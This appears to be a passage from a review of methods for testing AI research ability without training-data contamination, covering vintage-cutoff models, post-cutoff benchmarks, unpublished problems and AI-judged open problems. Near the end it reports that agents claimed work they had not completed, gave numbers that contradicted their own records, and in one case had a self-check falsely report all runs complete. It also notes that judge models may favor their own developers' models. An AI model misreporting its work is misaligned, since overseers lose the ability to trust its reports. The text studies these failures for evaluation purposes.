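*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents the third model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters. The team trained it on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. They put more effort into finding and documenting leaks than the other two teams did.

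### How later knowledge gets in

Dates in library catalogs are a major source of contamination. A serial's catalog date may be the year it began, which lets later volumes pass a date filter. TypewriterLM generated a statement that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, five years after the model's cutoff. Luo and colleagues identified the likely source as *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a serial that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model could generate a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because the journal of the US House of Representatives is cataloged under 1789.

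A document dated before the cutoff can still contain later text. Publishers add introductions and footnotes to old books, and libraries add stamps and catalog notes. Luo and colleagues mention a model of London English from 1800 to 1875 that produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Such a stamp is harmless in itself, but a modern editor's introduction to an old physics book could explain which of the book's ideas turned out to be wrong.

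Levine and colleagues found that, with a fixed amount of computing, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions of scanned text reaches only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to 70%. Newer transcription systems based on AI models are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts into the old text. The team is therefore developing a transcription system for historical text.

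The last route for contamination is the training that teaches a text predictor to answer questions. Developers usually use example conversations written by people or other models, and either kind would bring in modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues began with question-and-answer pairs drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge Talkie's answers, and trained on conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, a smaller version of Talkie answered in lists, like a web article. A modern judge could similarly favor answers that lean toward modern physics, even if it never states a modern fact.

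This matters most when the discovery itself is being judged. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version of Hla's model trained with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good answers, to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics can't explain. The model scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation. If the rewards reflect what physicists learned later, they can steer the model toward the right theory. The published version comes from the training step with the highest evaluation score, which tends to make the score higher than it would be on new questions.

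Luo and colleagues restricted the tuning data much more tightly. Each example answer could contain only words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote questions to fit 1,000 of these answers, and people checked them. They then trained TypewriterLM itself to write questions for most of the larger set of 287,860 pairs. An automated judge preferred answers from the standard GPT-1900, which is less than half TypewriterLM's size, in 53.5% to 58% of comparisons, so the restriction may have made TypewriterLM less useful.

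### Testing whether a model keeps to its cutoff

To check the cutoff, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 dated events from Wikipedia's timelines, covering 1700 to 2025, and applied two tests. The first measures how surprising a model finds the description of an event together with its year:

bits per byte = NLL / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

Surprise is measured in bits per byte, and a higher value means the model assigned the text a lower probability. If a model's training cutoff holds, surprise should increase around the cutoff date. The untuned TypewriterLM averages 1.24 bits per byte for events before 1913 and 1.60 for later ones. Talkie goes from 1.14 to 1.61 at its own cutoff. The curve for Llama 3.1, a modern model, stays fairly flat across the same centuries.

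An increase like this shows that most of the training text is old, but an average over hundreds of events can't rule out a few leaks. Part of the increase may come from unfamiliar vocabulary, because descriptions of later events mention things like television and satellites.

In the second test, the model must say what an event was and when it happened. Luo and colleagues removed events whose descriptions revealed the year, and kept the 1,744 that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could answer correctly. Gemini then graded the vintage models' answers. Under the stricter standard, an answer had to give the right year and a true fact that wasn't in the question. The table shows the tuned models' results under the looser standard, which requires only the additional fact.

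| Model | Training text | Cutoff | Events recalled from before the cutoff | Events recalled from after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 260 billion tokens | 1930 | 53.3% of 719 | 0.9% of 1,025 |
| TypewriterLM | 54 billion tokens | 1913 | 20.3% of 576 | 0.6% of 1,168 |
| GPT-1900 | 22 billion tokens | 1900 | 13.5% of 498 | 0.2% of 1,246 |

The low rates in the last column are less reassuring when compared with the column before. TypewriterLM recalls only a fifth of the events its training text could legitimately cover, so it would probably fail to recall most leaked events too. If it recalled both kinds equally well, a rate of 0.6% would mean that about 3% of the later events had leaked (0.6/20.3). The same calculation gives about 1.7% for Talkie. These estimates are crude and probably too low, because a leaked fact tends to appear in fewer documents than a legitimate one. The test caught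 only two or three events in GPT-1900's standard base, even though that base is known to contain some later text.

Researchers also have to run the test on the version of the model that will do the research task. Before tuning, Talkie recalled 8.8% of the earlier events and 0.3% of the later ones. Tuning made it much easier to get existing knowledge out of the model, including the leaked knowledge.

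Levine and colleagues found more by questioning their models directly. An earlier Talkie with 7 billion parameters could answer questions about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal laws, and the 13-billion version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. In the same report, they still call vintage models "contamination-free by construction", which is true only if the corpus contains no text from after the cutoff date.

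A low leak rate on famous events doesn't show that a physics test is free of contamination. A single misdated physics journal could spoil a relativity test without giving the model any information about either world war. Testers should also question the model, in several wordings, about the target result and the work that followed from it, and search the corpus for the characteristic terms and equations of both.

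### Disguising the history for a modern model

Training a model from scratch is expensive. A cheaper option is to give a modern model an old problem with the names removed and hope the model doesn't recognize it. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues), for example, strips the technical vocabulary from landmark discoveries and poses them as conceptual puzzles.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a paper mainly about discovery systems that accept empty results, shows in an appendix experiment how much such a disguise can change the results. A 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model was given two competing explanations and had to pick the "reinterpretation", the one that keeps the same predictions with less assumed structure. The experiment used three historical episodes and two constructed ones, with twelve trials of each under every condition. In one historical episode, the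 choice was between relativity and Lorentz's theory, which relied on an undetectable medium called the ether. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Episode | Original names | Renamed, statistics kept | Renamed, statistics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or gray dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
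| Two constructed cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The "statistics" measure how well each explanation fits the data. Keeping them didn't help, so the model wasn't failing for lack of that information. Relativity was the exception to the general drop. Its equations contain the factor (1 − v²)^(−1/2), which is recognizable whatever the variables are called. Excluding relativity, the model was right in only 35% and 42% of the renamed trials.

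The paper concludes that on these episodes the model behaves as if it were recalling the answer rather than judging it. The constructed cases make this less certain. If they were new to the model, it couldn't have remembered them, but its accuracy on them still fell from 83% to 25% when the names were changed. Accuracy on the dark energy and quasicrystal episodes together also started at 83% but fell only to 46%. Familiar names may make a physical argument easier to follow, so removing them may make the problem harder even when the model isn't relying on memory. The paper cites evidence that renaming affects accuracy even in school arithmetic, and it doesn't extend its conclusion beyond its five episodes.

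A tester who disguises historical tasks therefore needs to check whether the model can still identify them and how much the disguise itself lowers performance. The tester can ask the model which episode the disguised text describes, and set aside the tasks it identifies. Disguising relativity would require different mathematics as well as different names, perhaps an equivalent formulation that textbooks don't use. To estimate how much the disguise itself lowers performance, the tester can apply it to invented problems of similar difficulty. Only a larger drop on the historical tasks suggests that the model relied on recall to solve the undisguised versions.

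Choosing between two finished explanations is also easier than thinking of one. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built *Chronologic*, a benchmark of 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930, and found that reasoning models can typically recognize the weakness of their own answers. A model that picks the right theory in a disguised two-way choice may still be unable to produce it.

### Why a failure is hard to interpret

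Suppose a clean model with a 1911 cutoff is given the elevator thought experiment, the anomalies and plenty of time, and doesn't find general relativity. The obvious explanation is that the model isn't very good. On the harder part of ARC, a school science test where most questions have four answer options, the untuned TypewriterLM scores 27.9% and Talkie 35.6%, while guessing would score about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters than either, scores 51.6%. If a model this weak at school science failed to discover general relativity, that would not be evidence about whether a more capable model could.

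Some of this weakness comes from the modern wording of the tests. Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday questions from a common-sense test in older English, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. The modern model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 66.2% to 54.0% but was still well ahead. Tasks for a vintage model should therefore use the language of its period.

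Underwood and colleagues found something similar with questions about the past. When they measured the probability each model assigned to the right answers, the untuned Talkie scored 44.0% on questions of knowledge and inference, against its modern twin's 34.1%. But when models had to write their own answers, as a research task requires, vintage models did clearly worse than commercial ones.

The model may also lack the sources it would need. Einstein published in German, and much of the geometry he needed was in German, French or Italian, but all three models were trained almost entirely on English text. TypewriterLM's only dedicated collection of scientific papers, from the Royal Society, makes up 0.13% of its corpus, although the Harvard books also include science. A fair version of Hassabis's test would need to confirm that the model had access to roughly what a physicist in 1911 could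 read, in a form it can use.

Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be a big improvement on Talkie, but still far behind the systems whose research ability people now want to measure. The amount of text from before 1911 is fixed, although better transcription and the inclusion of more languages would make more of it usable.

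Results from modern systems are another reason not to read too much into the failures. Zhang describes an experiment by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, in which a model trained on simulated planets never found Newton's law of gravity and instead produced a different wrong law for each planetary system. In May 2026, a general AI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős. Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance, though one that combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. The small, specialized model's failure would have been a poor predictor of what the large, general model could do.

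A success would be much more informative. If a model whose corpus had been thoroughly searched for leaks derived the main equations of general relativity, the result would be difficult to explain by memory, and the model's small size would make it more impressive. A failure on relativity would mean little unless the tester showed that the model could take smaller steps of the same kind, such as deriving a result that physicists reached soon after the cutoff with methods they already had.

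The same method could in theory work for papers in newer fields, such as the machine-learning papers in *RSI-Atlas*. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with yearly cutoffs between 2000 and 2024, built mainly to test financial forecasts. A model with a 2016 cutoff could attempt the density-estimation tasks without having read any of the papers in that chain. But the largest of these models has 4 billion parameters and would probably struggle to write the code.

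## Building tasks from results published after training

To test today's strongest models, a builder can write tasks from papers published too recently for those models to have read. In a rolling design, the builder replaces older tasks with ones from newer papers as models with later cutoffs arrive. This is meant to ensure that every task comes from after the cutoff of the models under test, and nobody has to train a special model.

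MathArena, a platform that tests language models on research mathematics, builds its ArXivMath test from recent preprints. A model must find the exact answer to a question that one of these preprints settles. The team makes a new edition from each month's preprints and retires it after three months (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks*). Of the 387 questions written between December 2025 and October 2026, 157 were still active. A language model screens new abstracts, rejects about 95% of them, and writes one question from the full text of each remaining paper. A second automated pass checks for ambiguous answers and for questions that give their answer away, and a person reviews what is left. An edition costs about $100 in model calls and takes a reviewer a day. Even so, the team skipped July 2026 because it couldn't pay to create the edition and run the models on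 it.

The models can run calculations during these tests but have no internet access, so they can't look up the source papers. The best overall score on MathArena's active tests still rose from just under 20% to 80.6% within a year. One of the three tests measures whether a model refuses to "prove" a false claim, so the overall score doesn't only measure how often models solve new problems.

### Finding out when a result became public

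A result is usually public before the date on its published paper. Suppose hydrologists add a sixth result to the river series, F, which corrects the forecast for ice. They give a recorded talk on F in June 2026, post the code in August and a preprint in September, and publish the paper in a journal in November. A model whose training data runs to July could have learned the idea from the talk, so the builder should date F to June.

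Some conferences also make papers public early by posting submissions online during review. One of the papers that *ResearchGym* draws on first appeared as a preprint on 22 January 2025. It was a submission to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that posts submissions this way, so the text was probably public by late 2024.

The builder then compares this date with each model's cutoff. Developers sometimes publish more than one cutoff, and the builder should use the latest plausible one. For Jamba Large 1.7, *LLMLagBench* lists both March 2024 and 22 August 2024 because the provider's documents differ. Measured boundaries, such as those of Li and colleagues, can be even later. Paleka and colleagues point to the release date as a strict bound. Using it also accounts for newer material from later training stages, but the builder must then exclude every task based on results published between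 the cutoff and the release.

If the system can search the web or the literature, the search also has to exclude everything from the first public trace onward. *ResearchGym* is inconsistent about its search limit, giving it as October 2024 in the main description and 31 December 2024 in the technical appendix. Two of its five source papers appeared as preprints on 21 and 23 October 2024, so the December limit would let them through. The builders also blocked 160 web addresses connected with the papers, and under the December limit that list would be the main protection.

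### Withholding a recent method

*ResearchGym* started with 1,387 papers that 2025 conferences had selected for special presentation, cut them to 90 with automated filters, and chose five of those by hand. It removed the new method from each paper's code to serve as the hidden reference, and kept the data, the scoring programs and the earlier methods. It then put the method back to check that the set-up could reproduce the published scores. The five papers yield 39 sub-tasks, on subjects such as training an image classifier on new categories without making it forget the old ones.

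An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It beat the strongest earlier method in 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The successful run was on explaining the predictions of time-series models. It scored 0.589 on one of the two main measures, above the withheld method's 0.463, but 0.525 on the other, below the earlier method's 0.573.

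Memory is an unlikely explanation for that success. GPT-5 has a stated cutoff of 30 September 2024, the paper first appeared in June 2025, and the agent's method differed from the paper's. The evidence against memory is weaker for the two October preprints, which appeared only about three weeks after the cutoff. Under the stricter rule, which counts from the release date, none of the five tasks would qualify, because all five papers were public before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

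A further experiment suggests that exposure would not have helped this agent much. The builders gave it a short description of the withheld method's main idea, without code or settings. On the image-classifier task, the agent implemented a faithful version and reached 78.5% accuracy, slightly below its best unaided run (80.4%) and well below the earlier method it had to beat (86.8%). Its main difficulty was carrying out experiments. A stronger model that can carry them out reliably might succeed because it knows the idea, so testers can't assume that the same leak would be harmless for such a model.

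### New papers with old answers

Recent papers can also supply short questions in bulk. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DBench-Bio, a monthly test built from the abstracts of highly ranked biology journals. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 writes one question and reference answer per abstract, then discards pairs that are off-topic, unclear or about a side finding. This process produced 4,231 questions for December 2025 and 3,791 for January 2026. The same model grades each tested model's answers from 1 to 5 against the reference answers.

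Yang and colleagues date each paper by the day PubMed, a database of medical literature, added it, because this is closer than the official publication date to when the paper became public. That date can still be months too late for a paper that first appeared as a preprint, as many in biology do. They also intended to test each model only on papers from after its release, but GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7 all came out between 11 and 23 December 2025, during the month that the first edition covers. Their training data had probably ended earlier, so the effect is likely to be small, but the December edition doesn't strictly guarantee that its papers came out after these models did.

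Yang and colleagues found low scores for all models. Searching PubMed for literature from before 30 November barely helped, but agents that alternated between reasoning and searching did better than the same model alone.

The low scores are hard to interpret because many of the answers are experimental findings. One question asks how brusatol, a plant compound, slows stomach cancer. The reference answer is a chain of events that starts when the compound binds to the enzyme P4HA2. The model instead suggested the NRF2 pathway, which researchers already knew brusatol affects. A biologist who hadn't seen the new experiment might well have given the same answer. The question may therefore measure whether a system can guess a laboratory result rather than derive one from what is already known.

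On other questions, a model could earn much of the credit from older knowledge even though the abstract is new. One asks how cancer cells evade the immune system, and its reference answer includes PD-L1, a protein that suppresses immune cells and that cancer drugs have targeted for about a decade. DBench-Bio's filters check whether a question is relevant, clear and central to the abstract, but not whether its answer is new. MathArena's checks do cover novelty, and since August 2026 its builders have favored questions that earlier papers had explicitly left open. In the August edition, 25 of 57 questions came from papers that resolved an open problem.

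New results are also open to distributional contamination, because they may follow a familiar pattern. Agents can strongly favor one pattern: in more than 20 *ResearchGym* runs on the image-classifier task, every method combined small add-on weight matrices with a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most for earlier categories. If a new paper uses the standard approach, an agent that always tries that approach will match it. A builder can check for this by first running a simple version of the standard approach. If it already does well, the builder can drop the task or narrow the claim.

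### Comparing proposals with later research

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compare AI research proposals with many later papers instead of one. They had AI agents search the literature of four computer science fields up to the end of 2025 and write research proposals. They compared the proposals, more than 90,000 from six models, with 11,566 papers that people published in those fields between January and August 2026.

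The comparison covers each document's citations and ideas. To compare ideas, a language model judges whether two documents share a type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and rarer matches count for more. Zhong and colleagues also compared the 2026 papers with one another to get a "human level". On average, the agents reached about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas. They matched human papers on problems far more often than on approaches.

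Four of the six models came out in the summer of 2026 or later and may have trained on some of the reference papers. Zhong and colleagues therefore included two older models as temporal controls, Llama 4 Scout (cutoff August 2024) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (cutoff February 2025). The older pair averaged 3.10 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the newer four averaged 1.68. If remembering the 2026 papers helped, the newer models should have matched more of the papers' ideas and scored higher.

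This makes a large benefit from exposure unlikely, but the controls differ from the newer models in much more than their training dates. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of all six models and received the lowest ratings in blind review. Whatever raised its matching score could have hidden a modest advantage from exposure in the newer models.

The human level also has a dependency confound. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the agents could retrieve only literature from 2025 or earlier, while the 2026 papers may draw on other work from 2026. In the river example, suppose a tester freezes the literature at the end of 2021 and uses D and E as the reference. E's author had read D, which first made the error from dams visible. A system that has only A to C lacks that observation, so its failure to propose E is weak evidence of poor judgment.

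The same difference can raise the human level. A paper from August 2026 may extend one from February, and the two will then match in a way that proposals based on the 2025 literature can't. Zhong and colleagues point out that nobody can reconstruct what each author had read. They treat the human level as a record of where research went, not as a score that people achieved under the same conditions. This problem doesn't affect comparisons among the agents, because they all searched the same literature. A tester could reduce it by comparing proposals only with papers from the first month or two after the freeze, since their authors did most of the work before the freeze.

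The surest way to avoid exposure is to collect the system's output before the answer exists. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a frozen set of evidence and asked them to predict later outcomes, such as which papers would win awards. They also asked for forecasts of the next year's benchmark results, which they could not yet score. Zhong and colleagues also plan to score proposals against papers that nobody has written yet. The drawback is that newer models may have replaced the tested one by the time the results arrive.

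### How a test set ages

Post-cutoff tasks expire as new models come out. Suppose that a builder has 60 tasks, ten from each month between June and November. For a model with a cutoff at the end of May, all 60 are clean. A newer model with a cutoff at the end of September leaves only the 20 tasks from October and November. If the model succeeds on half of its tasks, the standard error of its score is

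√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

which is 6.5 percentage points for 60 tasks and 11.2 for 20. If the builder also excludes October because the stated cutoff may be too early, ten tasks remain and the standard error is 15.8 points. These figures assume that the tasks are independent, and links between them would usually make the uncertainty larger. At ten new tasks a month, the builder would have to wait until the end of March to have 60 clean tasks again, even without that safety margin.

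Research tests have few tasks to lose as training cutoffs advance. *FIRE-Bench* has 40 tasks that its builders have run in full, and it lists comparable tests with between 7 and 23. With seven tasks and a 50% success rate, the standard error is 18.9 percentage points even before any tasks expire. *ResearchGym* has five source papers, all public by June 2025, so none of its tasks is post-cutoff for GPT-6-Astra, whose stated cutoff is April 2026. A large reference set lasts longer. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which has a March 2026 cutoff, may have seen 4,047 of the 11,566 papers in *IdeaTaste*, but 7,519 remain.

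Builders can replace tasks on a fixed schedule. LiveBench, a general test of language models, replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, so the whole set changes roughly every six months, according to *Position* (2026). A fixed schedule is easy to run, but a model whose training cutoff is more recent than the oldest questions still in use may have seen those questions in training.

Replacing tasks also makes scores harder to compare over time. Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately made ArXivMath harder when they changed how they wrote its questions in August 2026, so a tester can't measure improvement by comparing a new model's score on later editions with an older model's score on earlier ones. The tester has to run both models on the same tasks, and those tasks must be clean for the model with the later cutoff. In the 60-task example, that means scoring both models on the 20 tasks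 that are clean for the newer one, even though all 60 are clean for the older one.

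## Using unpublished and unsolved problems

Post-cutoff tasks depend on publication dates that are hard to establish. Test builders can avoid this difficulty by using problems that a researcher has solved but not published. The evaluator then has an answer to score against, and no web crawl can have collected it. Such problems are scarce, and each one loses its value soon after a test makes it public. Unsolved problems have no answer to leak, but evaluators must score attempts at them without an answer key.

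### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians started the First Proof project with ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had proved an answer to each in roughly five pages or less, but had never put the answers online or presented them in a talk (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them about a week after the questions. Until then, anyone could try the questions on any AI system.

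This round produced no official scores. The team didn't grade the solutions or check whether people had helped the systems, and it declined to call the set a benchmark because it had only ten questions and no grading scheme. The preparations also show how testing a problem can leak it. The team tried about 20 candidate questions on Google's and OpenAI's models, partly to see whether an answer already existed. It opted out of having its chats used for training, but Google still kept the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30 days.

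*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the second round. The organizers screened candidate problems through a service that barred model providers from keeping data. They also ran all the systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. The systems were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses, which are programs that direct publicly available models through many steps. Thirty mathematicians refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system wrote each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

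Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution across all systems, which is not the same as any one system scoring 70%. For example, if four systems each solved two problems that no other system solved, together they would solve eight of the ten, but each would score 20%. The models used for screening had solved none of the ten problems, so the results don't measure how systems would do on more routine questions.

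The individual solutions are more informative than the count. On Problem 5, about differential equations with random terms, one system's correct proof took a different approach from the contributors' proof. If the contributors' proof had leaked, the system would probably have followed it, so this is good evidence of independent work. Problem 2 was analogous to a problem whose solution its contributor had already published. Three systems solved it, all by translating the earlier proof. Several solutions copied that paper's phrasing and even its labels without citing it. Keeping the answer to Problem 2 unpublished therefore did not prevent derivative contamination.

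According to *From Solvers to Research*, the organizers released a third round on 14 October 2026, with five systems and ten new problems. The contributors' proofs could be up to twelve pages, up from eight in the second round. Both the problems and the scoring changed, so it would be a mistake to add the two rounds together or read a trend from them.

### Fifty calculations in theoretical physics

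*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gathered a larger set by asking for smaller problems. Physicists contributed 50 unpublished calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert a day or less. The answers are mostly numbers that are easy to check and hard to guess. Many contributors altered a calculation from one of their recent papers. For example, one problem is to find the four-dimensional counterpart of a published result about a type of black hole in five-dimensional spacetime.

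Each agent attempted every problem once with web access and once without.

| Model | Solved with web access | Solved without web access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6-Astra reached 98% at an average cost of under $3 per problem. If the problems are independent, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 89% to almost 100%. It solved three more problems with web access than offline, but this is weak evidence that web access helped. Even if access made no difference, three changed results would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

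GLM-5.3 did better offline than with web access, largely because of a set of linked problems on electronic structure. In the run with web access, it made an early sign error that carried through the set. Because the problems depended on one another, this error was enough to reverse the comparison between the two runs.

Many of the problems need detailed formulas from the literature, which agents working offline usually had to recall. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. This would be a serious weakness in a test of discovery, but it doesn't undermine their claim that agents can carry out research calculations. They describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" work, in which known techniques extend an existing result. Before doing such a calculation, a physicist has to choose a good question and turn it into something calculable.

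The experts' answer key also contained errors. GPT-6-Astra at first appeared to have failed several more problems, but when the team consulted the contributors, the contributors found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and the agent's answers were right. Checking only the disagreements can't reveal mistakes that an agent and the key share, so a builder should also have a second expert solve a random sample of the problems, including some where the agent and the key agree.

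Unpublished answers can still leak. Some contributors used AI tools to solve their problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out a leak. They have since put all 50 problems online, and one solution has appeared in the literature. A model trained after that could score well because its training data included this material.

### Shadow evaluations

Graders can't use a checkable number to judge work on an open-ended question, such as how to control the personas that language models adopt. In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports two shadow evaluations, one on the question about personas and the other on how to detect when tabular data no longer resembles the data a model was built for.

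The authors wrote the questions without hinting at a promising approach. Agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full web access. The findings weren't online yet, so the agents couldn't look them up.

The authors gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors'. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them quickly. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

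Two failures are weak evidence about the success rate, since an agent that wrote acceptable papers half the time would have a one in four chance of failing both times. The logs are stronger evidence because they show similar faults in both runs. The team then repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw nearly all of those faults again.

The grading could also be biased. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approaches. Kapoor and Narayanan, two members of the team, add in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in the debate over AI systems automating AI research. The team released the reviews so that others could judge, and would like people who disagree with it to join future evaluations. During the runs, the team fixed a software bug, extended the deadline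 by a day and asked for a more readable draft, which if anything favored the agents.

### Scoring attempts on unsolved problems

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 82 unsolved problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. They range from Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 to a question from a paper first posted in 2025. The team favored problems for which a judge can check the decisive steps of a solution, for instance by testing a counterexample against the stated assumptions. Each of seven models attempted every problem once, with up to 12 hours and no internet access.

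Four language models then judged every attempt without a reference solution. Each judge worked out what a solution would have to establish and marked the attempt as solved, partial or unsolved. A partial result could be trivial (an easy special case), nontrivial (it removes part of the difficulty) or a breakthrough (it overcomes a central obstacle).

One problem is about counting the ways to give every link in a network a direction so that equal numbers point into and out of each node. The question is whether the error in an estimate by the chemist Linus Pauling's method vanishes as the number of links per node grows, whatever the size of the network. GPT-6-Astra proved a bound on the error that doesn't depend on network size, and all four judges marked the problem solved. Qwen3.8-Max gave only a partial result, with a proof for networks that aren't too large relative to the number of links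 per node.

The table shows how many of the 82 problems each judge marked as solved, for five of the seven models.

| Model making the attempt | Judge: GPT-5.6-Sol | Judge: Kimi-K3 | Judge: GLM-5.3 | Judge: Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-6-Astra's average is 14.0%, and no other model's is above about 7%. But all four judges were also among the models tested. GPT-5.6-Sol credited the two OpenAI models with more solutions than any other judge did, and the other three models with fewer. It may favor its own developer's models, or it may be better at finding errors in weak proofs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that only independent experts can settle this. The experts could start with the ten problems for which all four judges accepted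 the same attempt.

The judges differed even more over partial progress. Individual judges rated between 56% and 90% of Kimi-K3's unsuccessful attempts as nontrivial or better. A single score combining solved and partial results would therefore depend mostly on the choice of judge.

The choice of problems also affects the score. According to the Qwen judge, GPT-6-Astra solved eight of the physics problems and one of the mathematics problems. Li and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the problems they selected, because the mathematics problems tend to be broad, long-standing conjectures, while many of the physics problems extend a specific construction.

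### Follow-up papers without a reference answer

Many research projects don't produce a proof that a judge can check step by step. *Into the Unknown*, by Lee and colleagues, used the conditions that ten scientists had set for 15 follow-up projects. The agents received all the conditions in advance, along with the original paper, its code and its data. They had internet access and no time limit.

GPT-6-Astra judged the papers on three groups of conditions: whether the paper honestly described the work behind it, whether the submission was complete, and whether the results met the scientist's standard. It graded each paper four times. For every verdict, it gave a written justification and pointed to evidence (*Beyond fabrication*, 2026).

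Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 cases the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it hadn't completed. The 21 papers that passed came from GPT-6-Astra (11), GPT-5.6-Sol (6) and Opus 5.5 (4). Poor self-checking seems to be one cause. Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to confirm that it had run all its planned experiments, but took the list from its launch script, which omitted four. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete.

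No paper met all the conditions, but this is less dramatic than it sounds because failing a single condition was enough to fail a paper. Of the papers, 128 lacked adequate files or records, such as a plan timestamped before the evaluation. Only 83 missed the scientific targets, and the judge didn't fault the other 52 on them. If meeting 90% of the conditions had been enough, four of GPT-6-Astra's 15 papers would have reached the scientist's standard. Grading some human-written follow-ups in the same way would show how demanding the full list of conditions is.

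Fifteen projects are also a small sample for any one agent. An agent that met every condition on 18% of projects would fail on all 15 about one time in 20. GPT-6-Astra was both the judge and the highest-scoring agent. Grading each paper four times reduces random errors, but not any tendency of the judge to favor its own work.

### Checking that a problem is open

Some problems listed as open already have published solutions, as the Erdős list and the Banach space project showed. A builder who wants to claim that a system solved an open problem therefore needs better evidence that the problem was open than its appearance on a list.

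To check whether a problem is unpublished, the builder can start by asking people who work on it. Lee and colleagues asked each scientist for a direction that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. A specialist can still miss a result from another field that uses different terms, and AI systems can help because they search widely and translate between terminologies. In the second round of First Proof, preliminary AI tests eliminated two candidate problems. For one, an AI response immediately reduced the problem to a known result. For the other, an AI search found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. The builder should look for published results that imply the answer as well as for the exact statement.

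The builder can also compare runs with and without web access. Li and colleagues did this with Qwen3.8-Max, and the judge marked five problems as solved in each condition. If many of the 82 problems had solutions that were easy to find online, the model should have solved more with web access. But three of the five problems it solved with web access were not solved without it, and those three are worth checking against the literature again. With one run per condition, some of the difference between the two sets is probably chance.

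A positive control shows how good a literature search is. Suppose a builder adds ten problems with obscure published solutions to the list before handing it to the searchers. If they find only six of the ten solutions, they have probably missed some solutions to the other problems too. The builder should record the date of the search and repeat it after any successful attempt, because the solution often suggests new search terms.

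### Literature finds, rederivations and new proofs

A correct solution to a problem listed as open can be a literature find, a rederivation, or a new proof. A literature find is a published solution that the system located. A rederivation is an argument that the system produced for a problem that had already been solved. A new proof solves a problem that had no earlier solution.

Problem 397 on the Erdős list turned out to be an olympiad exercise, so it could lead only to the first two outcomes. A system could find the exercise in the literature or rederive the result unaided, but a system that had seen the exercise in training might produce the same proof from memory.

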